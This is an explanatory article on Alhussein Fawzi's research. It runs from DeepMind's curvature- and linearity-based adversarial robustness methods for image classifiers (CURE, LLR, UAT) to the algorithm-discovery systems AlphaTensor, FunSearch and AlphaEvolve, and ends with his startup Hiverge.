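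The flatter loss surface made the best attack easier to find, because the slope of the loss at an image was now a good guide to the loss nearby. With changes of up to 4 units per pixel, the original CIFAR-10 network kept 38 percent accuracy against the one-step fast gradient sign method and 0.2 percent against 20 steps of PGD. After the extra training, it kept 61.0 and 56.9 percent, so one step was nearly as effective as twenty.

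To explain why low curvature should help, the group approximated the loss by a quadratic function. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the label, g the gradient at the picture, and ν the largest curvature in any direction. The smallest l2 perturbation that changes the label then has a length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

and exactly this length if the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature. Suppose that ‖g‖ and c are both 1. On a flat surface the distance is 1, but it falls to 0.5 when ν is 4 and to 0.33 when ν is 12. The alignment was good in practice. The average cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction was 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

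Low curvature might still have been a by-product of adversarial training and not the reason it works. To test this, the group produced the flatness directly, without training on perturbed pictures. Their method, CURE, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

ℓ(x) + γ ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here z is a unit vector along the sign of the gradient, h is a small step and γ sets the weight of the penalty. On a flat surface the gradient is the same at both points, so the penalty is zero. Penalising curvature in every direction would take too much computation. The penalty uses only z because the surface curves strongly in just a few directions and the gradient tends to lie near them. It requires two gradient computations, compared with about ten for a strong attack, and the group applied it for only 20 passes through the data.

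The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures that the networks labelled correctly, before and after 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Training | ResNet-18, no attack | WideResNet-28, no attack | ResNet-18, attacked | WideResNet-28, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 94.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CURE | 81.2 | 83.1 | 36.3 | 41.4 |
| Adversarial | 79.4 | 87.3 | 43.7 | 45.8 |

On SVHN, with changes of up to 12/255, CURE reached 28.4 percent and adversarial training 33 percent. So flattening the loss reproduces most of the benefit of adversarial training, which is strong evidence that low curvature is a cause of robustness. It may not be the only cause, because a gap of 4 to 7 points remains. The group suggested that their quadratic approximation misses some effects, or that they had not found the best settings for h and γ.

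They also checked for gradient masking. Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered the larger network's robust accuracy only from 41.4 to 41.1 percent. Under SPSA, an attack that does not use the network's gradients, its accuracy was 44.5 percent.

### Making the loss locally linear

CURE compares gradients at two points. Qin and colleagues, who included Fawzi, penalised the largest departure from linearity anywhere within the permitted range. Their measure is

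γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x) |

where γ is now the size of a gap and not a weight. The expression ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x) is the value that the slope at x predicts for the loss at x + δ. In the networks trained with one or two PGD steps, the gap was around 10. With four or more steps, it was around 0.1.

A bound on the damage follows in one line. The change in loss equals the change that the slope predicts plus the error of that prediction, and the error is at most γ. Therefore

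| ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) | ≤ | δ·∇ℓ(x) | + γ(ε, x)

For example, if an image has a single pixel x and the loss is ℓ(x) = x², the slope at x = 1 is 2. Increasing x by 0.5 raises the loss by 1.25. The slope accounts for 2 × 0.5 = 1 of this increase, and the gap is the remaining 0.25.

The method, called the local linearity regularizer (LLR), adds both terms to the ordinary loss, each with its own weight. It uses PGD to find the perturbation with the largest gap and evaluates the gradient term at that same perturbation, so the gradient term is not the worst case that the bound requires. Qin and colleagues also showed that, under a quadratic approximation, a small gap is enough to make the gradient term small when the network is fairly confident of the right label. Both terms helped in practice. Removing the gradient term lowered robust accuracy from 51.1 to 49.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0 to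 41.3 percent on ImageNet.

They compared LLR on CIFAR-10 with their own versions of CURE, adversarial training and TRADES. TRADES, a method from outside the group, penalises differences between a network's predictions for a picture and for its perturbed version. The table gives the accuracy of a 40-layer WideResNet at 8/255, and the attacks get stronger from left to right. The strongest, Multi-Targeted, targets each wrong label in turn.

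| Training | No attack | 20-step sign attack | Untargeted PGD | Multi-Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.27 | 57.94 | 55.26 | 49.79 |
| CURE | 84.45 | 49.41 | 47.69 | 45.51 |
| TRADES | 88.11 | 53.03 | 51.65 | 50.53 |
| LLR | 86.28 | 56.44 | 54.95 | 52.81 |

Adversarial training leads in every column but the last, where it drops more than 5 points and LLR drops only 2. Using only the weaker attacks would have wrongly ranked adversarial training above LLR. LLR's lead is modest, since the published TRADES network, which has a different architecture, scored 52.58 percent under the same attack.

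On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, LLR reached 47.0 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7 percent for adversarial training. It used two PGD steps instead of 30, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processor cores. The accuracy figures come from an untargeted attack on 1,000 pictures, because trying all 1,000 labels would have taken days. At 16/255, LLR lost its advantage, and every method scored below 8 percent. The researchers doubted that this larger limit was a fair test. In one of their examples, the attack erased the kerb beside a bobsleigh and added faint objects to the white background.

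The speed-up only partly carried over to CIFAR-10. With two steps, LLR reached 44.5 percent on a 28-layer network, while adversarial training scored zero. But the best CIFAR-10 results came from LLR with 10 or 15 steps, which takes at least as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

### Training without labels

Adversarially trained networks also have trouble generalising. On CIFAR-10 they could reach nearly 100 percent robust accuracy on the training pictures but only 46 percent on new ones. Earlier theory had suggested that robustness needs far more data than ordinary accuracy. Because labels are expensive, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues asked in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) whether the extra pictures need to be labelled.

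An attack can succeed in two ways. Either the network had the picture wrong already, or its label changes somewhere within the permitted range. Hence

error under attack ≤ ordinary error + share of pictures whose label can change

Only the first term depends on the true labels, and the second is larger. The network with 46 percent robust accuracy correctly classified 87 percent of unperturbed pictures, so ordinary errors accounted for 13 percentage points of its robust error and changes in the predicted label for 41.

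Uesato and colleagues, again including Fawzi, proposed two forms of unsupervised adversarial training (UAT). The online-target form uses the network's current prediction for an unlabelled image as the target and penalises the largest departure from it that PGD can find. The fixed-target form trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to label the unlabelled ones, and then runs adversarial training as if those labels were correct. The combination, UAT++, worked better than either form alone.

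In the main test, the researchers kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and removed them from another 32,000. Training on the 4,000 alone gave 32.5 percent accuracy against a 20-step attack. Adding the unlabelled pictures raised this to 54.1 percent, and restoring their labels would have given 55.5 percent. Wrong labels did little harm, and even when the first classifier mislabelled 48 percent of the pictures, the fixed-target method beat training on the labelled pictures alone by 6.3 points. This fits the idea that the network mainly learns stability from the extra pictures, and that a wrong but consistent label is almost as useful for this as a right one.

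The researchers then added pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered by web searches, to the full CIFAR-10 training set. They kept pictures whose search terms matched a CIFAR-10 class and ranked them with a trained CIFAR-10 classifier. With 200,000 extra pictures and a 106-layer network, robust accuracy under the Multi-Targeted attack reached 56.30 percent, compared with 52.58 percent for TRADES. Most of that gain depended on the larger network, since the extra pictures added only 0.77 points at 34 layers, the depth used in TRADES. Using 500,000 pictures lowered the score to 48.99 percent, apparently because too many of them showed something outside the ten classes.

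Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, independently developed nearly the same method as UAT with fixed targets, using the TRADES loss and 500,000 images from the Tiny Images dataset. In a control experiment, ordinary training on the same extra images gave 96.4 percent accuracy without an attack and essentially zero under attack, so the extra data improve robustness only when the training is adversarial.

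### How the results held up

Many defences from these years failed when other researchers tested them with stronger attacks. In 2020 Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning and includes one that uses no gradients. A network fails on a picture if any of the four attacks succeeds. They ran it on 49 published networks and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at 8/255.

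| Method | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3 | 33.70 |
| CURE, WideResNet-28 | 41.4 | 38.50 |
| Adversarial training | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| LLR | 52.81 | 52.84 |
| UAT++ | 56.30 | 56.03 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5 | 59.53 |

LLR was the only network whose score did not fall. It had already been tested with 200 PGD steps from 180 starting points, an attack that takes more computation than AutoAttack. UAT++ had been tested in a similar way. CURE and adversarial training both lost nearly 3 points, so CURE remained a real but weaker defence. LLR lost its narrow lead over TRADES, because the published TRADES network scored 53.08 percent at an almost identical limit of 0.031. Croce and Hein did not test LLR's ImageNet network.

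### Flexible classifiers with a locally linear loss

The success of CURE and LLR seems to conflict with Fawzi's 2015 argument that classifiers are fragile because they are too inflexible. It also seems to contradict Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who blamed the fragility on excessive linearity. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noted this second conflict and called their result somewhat surprising.

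The conflict largely disappears once distance is taken into account. CURE and LLR encourage the loss to be linear only within a small range around each picture, while the 2015 argument concerns the shape of the boundary across the whole input space. A network can be almost linear near each picture and bend strongly between them, and it needs considerable flexibility to do both.

Linearity alone also doesn't ensure robustness, because the loss can still rise steeply. If the loss is exactly linear, the worst l-infinity perturbation raises it by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes for all the pixel values. With an average absolute slope of 0.1 over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of 8/255 in each raises the loss by 9.6, which cuts the probability of the true label about 15,000-fold. Goodfellow's explanation concerns this accumulation of small slopes, which LLR's gradient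 term penalises directly.

Experiments with larger networks support the case for flexibility. When Uesato and colleagues added 200,000 pictures, their 34-layer network did poorly even on its training data. Robust accuracy rose from 53.35 percent with 34 layers to 55.04 percent with 70 and 56.30 percent with 106.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*RobustBench*, the standard leaderboard for defended image classifiers, ranks them by accuracy under AutoAttack and accepts stronger attacks designed for a particular defence. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reported that the leaderboard's best scores were 75.28 percent on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, and 62.12 percent on ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so higher scores may exist elsewhere.

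Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues set both records in *MeanSparse* (2024). Their method takes an adversarially trained network and reduces the variation of its internal features around their average, which weakens perturbations more than it harms ordinary accuracy. It raised the CIFAR-10 record by 1.6 points and the ImageNet record by 2.6, so most of the robustness still comes from adversarial training.

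Bartoldson and colleagues had already reached 74 percent on CIFAR-10. They used ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss, which penalises unstable predictions much as UAT does with online targets. They also trained on 300 million synthetic pictures. Their networks thus still learned stability from pictures that nobody had labelled by hand, but the pictures came from generative models instead of web searches. They did not penalise curvature or nonlinearity.

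Training robust networks with little compute, the problem that CURE and LLR addressed, is still unreliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs. With a safeguard added, none of four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45 percent accuracy under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18. That is far above CURE's 33.70 percent on the same type of network, but a slower method using multi-step attacks did better.

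Robust networks are also still less accurate on ordinary pictures. The record CIFAR-10 network labels 93.6 percent of unperturbed pictures correctly, against 99.5 percent for the best undefended network. On ImageNet the figures are 78.8 and 91.0 percent. Bunzel found that part of this gap comes from differences in architecture. Defended networks scored on average 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10, and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet, than undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

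Larger networks and more data are unlikely to close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to their results and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90 percent. In a small study, people also scored about 90 percent on the attacked pictures, because roughly a tenth no longer looked like their original class and a changed label was arguably correct. Even reaching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

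### DeepMind's robust and verified AI programme

The three papers were part of a wider effort at DeepMind. Pushmeet Kohli led its robust machine learning group, according to his speaker biography at the London School of Economics (LSE). *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) divided DeepMind's work into three areas. Adversarial testing searches for inputs on which a model fails, robust learning trains models to avoid such failures, and formal verification tries to prove that no failures exist within a stated range of inputs.

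CURE, LLR and UAT are all methods for training robust networks. Fawzi and Moosavi-Dezfooli contributed equally as first authors of the CURE paper. Fawzi also co-wrote the LLR paper, led by Qin, and the UAT paper, led by Uesato, Alayrac and Huang. Of the three papers, Kohli co-wrote only LLR and UAT.

Fawzi is not an author of the programme's 2019 overview, and other DeepMind researchers developed the Multi-Targeted attack. In the abstract for a talk at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Dvijotham credited advances in verification to joint work with the "Robust and Verified AI team" and outside collaborators, without naming Fawzi. Fawzi worked on proofs in a separate project, which trained a network to search for them.

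## From robustness to discovering algorithms

In *Learning dynamic polynomial proofs*, Fawzi, Fawzi and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to search for proofs of polynomial inequalities one step at a time. The network learned by reinforcement learning, using trial and error to earn a higher reward.

Their test problem was to bound the size of the largest stable set in a graph, meaning a group of nodes with no two connected. Each node has a variable x that equals 1 if the node is in the group and 0 if not. If two nodes are connected, the product of their variables must be zero. For three nodes that are all connected to each other, 1 − x₁ and 1 − x₂ are both at least zero, so their product, 1 − x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂, is also at least zero. The last term is zero, which leaves 1 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. Multiplying this by 1 − x₃ gives 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ ≥ 0, so the group contains at most one of the three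 nodes.

The standard method writes down all products up to a fixed degree l and uses a linear program to combine them, rather than building on intermediate results like this. The number of products grows as nˡ for a graph of n nodes, and if every node is connected to every other, the exact bound requires degree n.

The network instead chose which known inequality to multiply next, and by what. After each step, a small linear program computed the best bound that the inequalities found so far could prove. The reward was the improvement in that bound, so no human proofs were necessary. On graphs of 50 nodes, twice the size of those in training, the average bound was 8.89, using a linear program of size 200. The standard method at degree 5 gave 10.0 with a program of size 2.6 million, and choosing steps at random gave 31.6. On a graph of n nodes, the standard method at degree l can never prove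 a bound below n/l, which is 10 here.

In its methods, this work lies between the two halves of Fawzi's career. As in his later work, a network guides a search, a computer scores each step, and any finished result is correct by construction. But Fawzi didn't mention the proofs in a 2025 Mindstone talk, *Algorithm Discovery with The Hive*, where he dated the idea of discovering algorithms to about May 2018 and named matrix multiplication as the first problem.

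### Matrix multiplication as a game

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries of the result. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, by multiplying sums of entries and reusing the products. Two of his seven products are

m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁ and m₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)

The sum of m₂ and m₄ is a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁, the lower left entry of the result. Strassen's method uses m₂ again for the lower right entry and m₄ again for the upper left.

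The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so the method can be applied repeatedly. Applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7² = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For N × N matrices, the number of multiplications grows as about N^2.81 instead of N³.

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) introduced AlphaTensor, a system that searches for such algorithms. It represents matrix multiplication as a three-way array of numbers, or tensor. For 2 × 2 matrices the array is 4 × 4 × 4, with one dimension for the entries of each input matrix and one for those of the result. A cell contains 1 if the product of its two input entries contributes to its output entry, and 0 otherwise.

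Each multiplication in an algorithm like Strassen's corresponds to three vectors, u, v and w. The first two hold the coefficients of the two sums being multiplied, and w holds the weight of their product in each output. Together they form an array whose cell (i, j, k) is uᵢvⱼwₖ. Any R such arrays that add up to the full array for matrix multiplication give an algorithm with R multiplications, and the smallest possible R is the full array's tensor rank.

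The search for an algorithm then becomes a single-player game. The player starts with the full array, subtracts one simple term per move, and finishes when only zeros are left. The player loses one point per move. A player who reaches the move limit also receives a penalty equal to an upper bound on the number of terms needed to clear the rest of the array. The algorithm with the fewest multiplications therefore gets the best score.

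For most sizes of interest there are more than 10¹² possible moves at each turn, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. DeepMind built AlphaTensor by adapting AlphaZero, its program for those games. A neural network takes the remaining array as input, proposes a sample of moves and estimates the final score. A tree search then tries sequences of these moves, favouring those with good estimates and those it has rarely explored. The network trains on the finished games.

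The team also trained the network on 5 million arrays with known solutions. They made each array by adding up random simple terms, which is far easier than breaking a given array into such terms. They also rewrote the target array in about 100,000 coordinate systems, since a solution in any of them converts back into a solution of the original. Training took about a week.

The table shows the main results, in number of multiplications.

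| Matrices | Arithmetic | Best before | AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | Modulo 2 | 49 | 47 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | Modulo 2 | 98 | 96 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | Ordinary | 80 | 76 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | Ordinary | 49 | 49 |

The 4 × 4 record received the most attention, because nobody had improved on Strassen's 49 in over fifty years. But it holds only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. An algorithm that relies on 1 + 1 being 0 gives wrong answers for ordinary numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 different 4 × 4 algorithms with 49 multiplications, but none with 48.

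The researchers combined the algorithms for small matrices to reduce the number of multiplications needed for more than 70 larger sizes. They also noticed a pattern in AlphaTensor's solutions for multiplying small skew-symmetric matrices by vectors. They used it to derive a method for n × n matrices that needs (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, about half as many as earlier methods, and proved that it works for every n.

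### Better counts without a neural network

Within weeks, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) beat one of AlphaTensor's records. *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z₂⁵ˣ⁵* shows how to multiply 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 with 95 multiplications. They started from AlphaTensor's algorithm, which uses 96, and transformed it until they could remove one multiplication. They also found a new 4 × 4 algorithm with 47 multiplications, starting from the textbook method, which uses 64.

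They explained their technique in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022). Suppose an algorithm computes two products that share a factor, A·B and A·B′, and adds the first to one set of outputs and the second to another. It could instead compute A·(B + B′) for the first set, then subtract A·B′ from that set and add it to the second. This "flip" leaves the result and the number of multiplications unchanged, but after many random flips, two products may become identical and merge into one. This random walk matched the lowest known number of multiplications for every size up to 5 × 5 and improved on it in four cases. Two of the improvements, for 5 × 5 matrices and for 4 × 4 by 4 × 5, also held in ordinary arithmetic.

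So AlphaTensor's best-known result did not require deep learning, although the first algorithm with 95 multiplications built on AlphaTensor's output. The system showed that decades-old multiplication counts could still be reduced.

Flip graphs have since become a research area of their own. Researchers added moves that temporarily increase the number of terms, which lets a walk reach any algorithm from any other. *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (2025) searched in arithmetic modulo 3 and found algorithms that involve dividing by 2. A search modulo 2 can't find these, because 2 equals 0 in that arithmetic. Searches modulo 2 have also continued, and *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (2026) moved the walks onto graphics processors.

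### Whether fewer multiplications save time

Using fewer multiplications does not necessarily make a program faster. These algorithms need extra additions, and the running time on a real chip also depends on moving data and on how the compiler groups operations. The 47-multiplication algorithm does not help train neural networks, because they do not calculate modulo 2.

Fawzi and colleagues added the measured running time to AlphaTensor's reward so that it would look for algorithms that were fast in practice. They cut matrices of 8,192 × 8,192 numbers into 16 blocks and searched for the fastest way to combine the blocks on two chips, an Nvidia V100 and a Google TPU v2. AlphaTensor's algorithms used 49 block multiplications instead of 64, as Strassen's does, which saves at most 23 percent of the multiplication work. They ran faster than Strassen's even though they needed more additions, because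 the compiler could fuse their operations more efficiently. An algorithm tuned for one chip did less well on the other. The gains therefore depend on the hardware, and there is no reason to assume that they carry over to the chips of 2026.

Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues, including Fawzi, described a later version of the system, AlphaTensor-Quantum, in *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (2024). It minimises the number of T gates, the operations that need the most resources in an error-corrected quantum computer. The system represents a circuit as a three-way array modulo 2 and breaks the array into simple terms, each of which corresponds to one T gate. On a set of arithmetic circuits, it needed fewer T gates than earlier methods. For multiplication in finite fields, it found a method similar to Karatsuba's, a classical method in which the number of operations grows as about m^1.58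 for m-bit inputs instead of m². It also matched the best human designs for some circuits used in factoring and in simulating chemistry.

### FunSearch

In Mindstone's recording, Fawzi said AlphaTensor took some of the world's best reinforcement learning researchers years to build, an effort nobody could repeat for every problem. The next system used a language model to write ordinary computer programs and searched through those.

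*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called FunSearch, short for searching in the function space. Fawzi was the paper's last-named author. The researchers supply a program that is missing one function, along with an evaluator that scores the program's output. The language model receives a prompt containing two earlier versions of the function, the weaker one first, and writes a new version. The evaluator runs the new version, discards it if it fails or takes too long, and otherwise stores it with its score. High-scoring and short versions are the most likely to appear in later prompts.

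The system evolves several separate populations of programs. Every four hours it deletes the weaker half and restarts each from the best program of a surviving population, so that the search doesn't get stuck. The language model, Codey, received no extra training for these problems, and the results took about a million samples. It didn't matter if most of its proposals were useless, because the evaluator filtered them out.

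FunSearch's main mathematical test was the cap set problem. A cap set is a set of points in n dimensions, with every coordinate 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Lines wrap around at the edges. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine possible points. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions. FunSearch evolved a function that assigns each point a priority, and a fixed program then added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. In eight dimensions this produced a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, but only in 4 of 140 runs.

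The team also raised the lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow. Their size increases roughly as Cⁿ, and the best lower bound on C had been 2.2180. The new 512-point set gives only 512^(1/8), or about 2.18, so they searched for a better way to combine small cap sets into large ones. The first program they found raised the bound to 2.2184. When they read its code, they saw that it treated certain groups of three coordinates symmetrically. Noticing this let them restrict the search to constructions with such symmetries, which made it much smaller, and they reached 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, though the new bound is still far below the upper bound of 2.756.

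The second test was online bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. Two simple, common rules are first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the fullest bin that still has room. The table shows the percentage of extra bins each rule used compared with a theoretical minimum. OR1 and OR4 are the smallest and largest of four standard benchmark sets, and the other items come from a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling problems.

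| Rule | OR1 | OR4 | Weibull, 5,000 items | Weibull, 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 6.42 | 5.23 | 4.23 | 4.00 |
| Best fit | 5.81 | 4.94 | 3.98 | 3.79 |
| FunSearch | 5.30 | 2.47 | 0.68 | 0.03 |

Many of FunSearch's rules put an item in the tightest bin only if it fills that bin almost completely. For example, an item of size 8 might arrive when one bin has 10 units free and another has 25. Best fit puts it in the first bin, leaving a gap of 2 that may never be filled. A FunSearch rule would tend to put it in the second, leaving 17 units for later items. The comparison favours FunSearch somewhat, because it evolved its rules on items similar to those in the test, while first fit and best fit are general-purpose. The results are good evidence that tailoring a rule to its data helps, but weaker evidence that FunSearch found a better rule for bin packing in general.

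FunSearch needs a fast evaluator and a score that rewards partial progress. Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave theorem proving as an example outside its scope, because a half-finished proof has no obvious score. The 2019 work on inequalities avoided this difficulty because each step could be scored by whether it tightened the bound.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, applied the same cycle of proposal and evaluation to whole programs. In 2025 it found a way to multiply 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method needs 49, and had previously been beaten only in arithmetic modulo 2. A podcast summary on VoiceRank credits the gain to large-scale evolutionary search, which did far better than asking a language model once. In its original form, AlphaTensor could not have found this algorithm because it chose coefficients from a short list of whole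 numbers. Its developers had warned that such a list might exclude good algorithms.

Kahn reports that AlphaEvolve also made matrix multiplication in Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster. Fawzi worked only on the early stages of AlphaEvolve, so the later team gets credit for the 48-multiplication result. Two members of that team, Matej Balog and Alexander Novikov, had also worked on AlphaTensor and FunSearch.

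### Hiverge

Fawzi founded Hiverge with Bernardino Romera-Paredes, FunSearch's first author, and his brother Hamza Fawzi, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge. The company launched publicly in September 2025 with $5 million in seed funding. Flying Fish Ventures led the round, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also invested. In October 2026, Tech.eu's *Nvidia bets on five UK startups* (2026) listed Hiverge among the companies in which Nvidia was taking a stake. *DeepMind alumni raise $40M for algorithm-hunting startup Hiverge* (Dina, 2026) reported a further $40 million on December 3, in a round led by the investment firm Plural. That brought the total to about $45 million.

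Its product, the Hive, extends the FunSearch approach to a customer's own code. The customer supplies the code, a description of the problem, sample data and an evaluation file that defines the goal, such as lower cost or fewer movements. AI agents then propose, test and combine algorithms over many generations.

Hiverge's best-documented example is its win in the Beluga Challenge, a competition in which Airbus asked entrants to plan how to load and store aircraft parts carried by its Beluga transport planes. Fawzi said that the Hive started from a planner that did nothing and ended with 1,600 lines of code that solved every scenario he showed. The win is stronger evidence than Hiverge's own performance figures because Airbus set the problem.

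The other figures are company claims. According to Kahn, the Beluga solution was 10,000 times faster than the existing algorithm, and the Hive made an already optimised machine learning training algorithm three times faster. The launch announcement, insideHPC's *Google DeepMind Alumni Launch ‘Algorithm Factory’ with $5M Seed Funding* (2025), reports an improvement of more than 15 percent on AI training benchmarks. Hiverge has also helped Airbus plan which pictures its observation satellites take while limiting costly movements, and the two companies are working on other satellite problems.

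### Fawzi's views on automating algorithm design

Fawzi's first argument for automation is that people invented many of the basic algorithms in use before modern computers existed. "There's mileage in using machine learning to try to improve on them," he said in Innovators Under 35's *Alhussein Fawzi*, a 2023 award profile. In his 2025 talk, he added that textbook algorithms have to work for every input, while a company needs one that works well on its own problems. He therefore wants algorithms to depend on data, much as the bin packing rules did. In December 2026 he told Dina that most of the economic value lies in this tailoring rather than in better general-purpose algorithms. Hiverge sells tailored algorithms, so he has a commercial interest in that view.

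Fawzi still sees a role for people, who state the problem and define success. Engineers can also read the resulting code before they use it. In the talk he contrasted such code with neural networks, which he called black boxes and not safe to deploy. He said nothing else about AI safety, alignment or governance in the talk, the award profile or his comments to the press about Hiverge.

### Competition from general models

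In the same talk, Fawzi said that asking a language model for a new algorithm produces either an incorrect one or one that already exists. That was out of date within about a year, when OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms for two of the most heavily studied problems in computing in October 2026. Scott Aaronson described them in *The Mathocalypse* the same month. One computes the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, and the other multiplies whole numbers. Both take very slightly fewer than n log n steps for inputs of size n. Many experts had believed that n log n was the best possible for multiplication.

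These results do not directly threaten Hiverge's business. They concern how the amount of computation grows for very large inputs, and such a small improvement may make no difference at practical sizes. Fawzi's argument about tailoring still applies, since a company's scheduling problem has its own data and its own measure of success. But a general model can also write code, run it against an evaluator and try again. Hiverge's published figures compare the Hive with existing algorithms and human-engineered methods. A fairer test in late 2026 would give a leading general model the same data, evaluator and amount of computing power.
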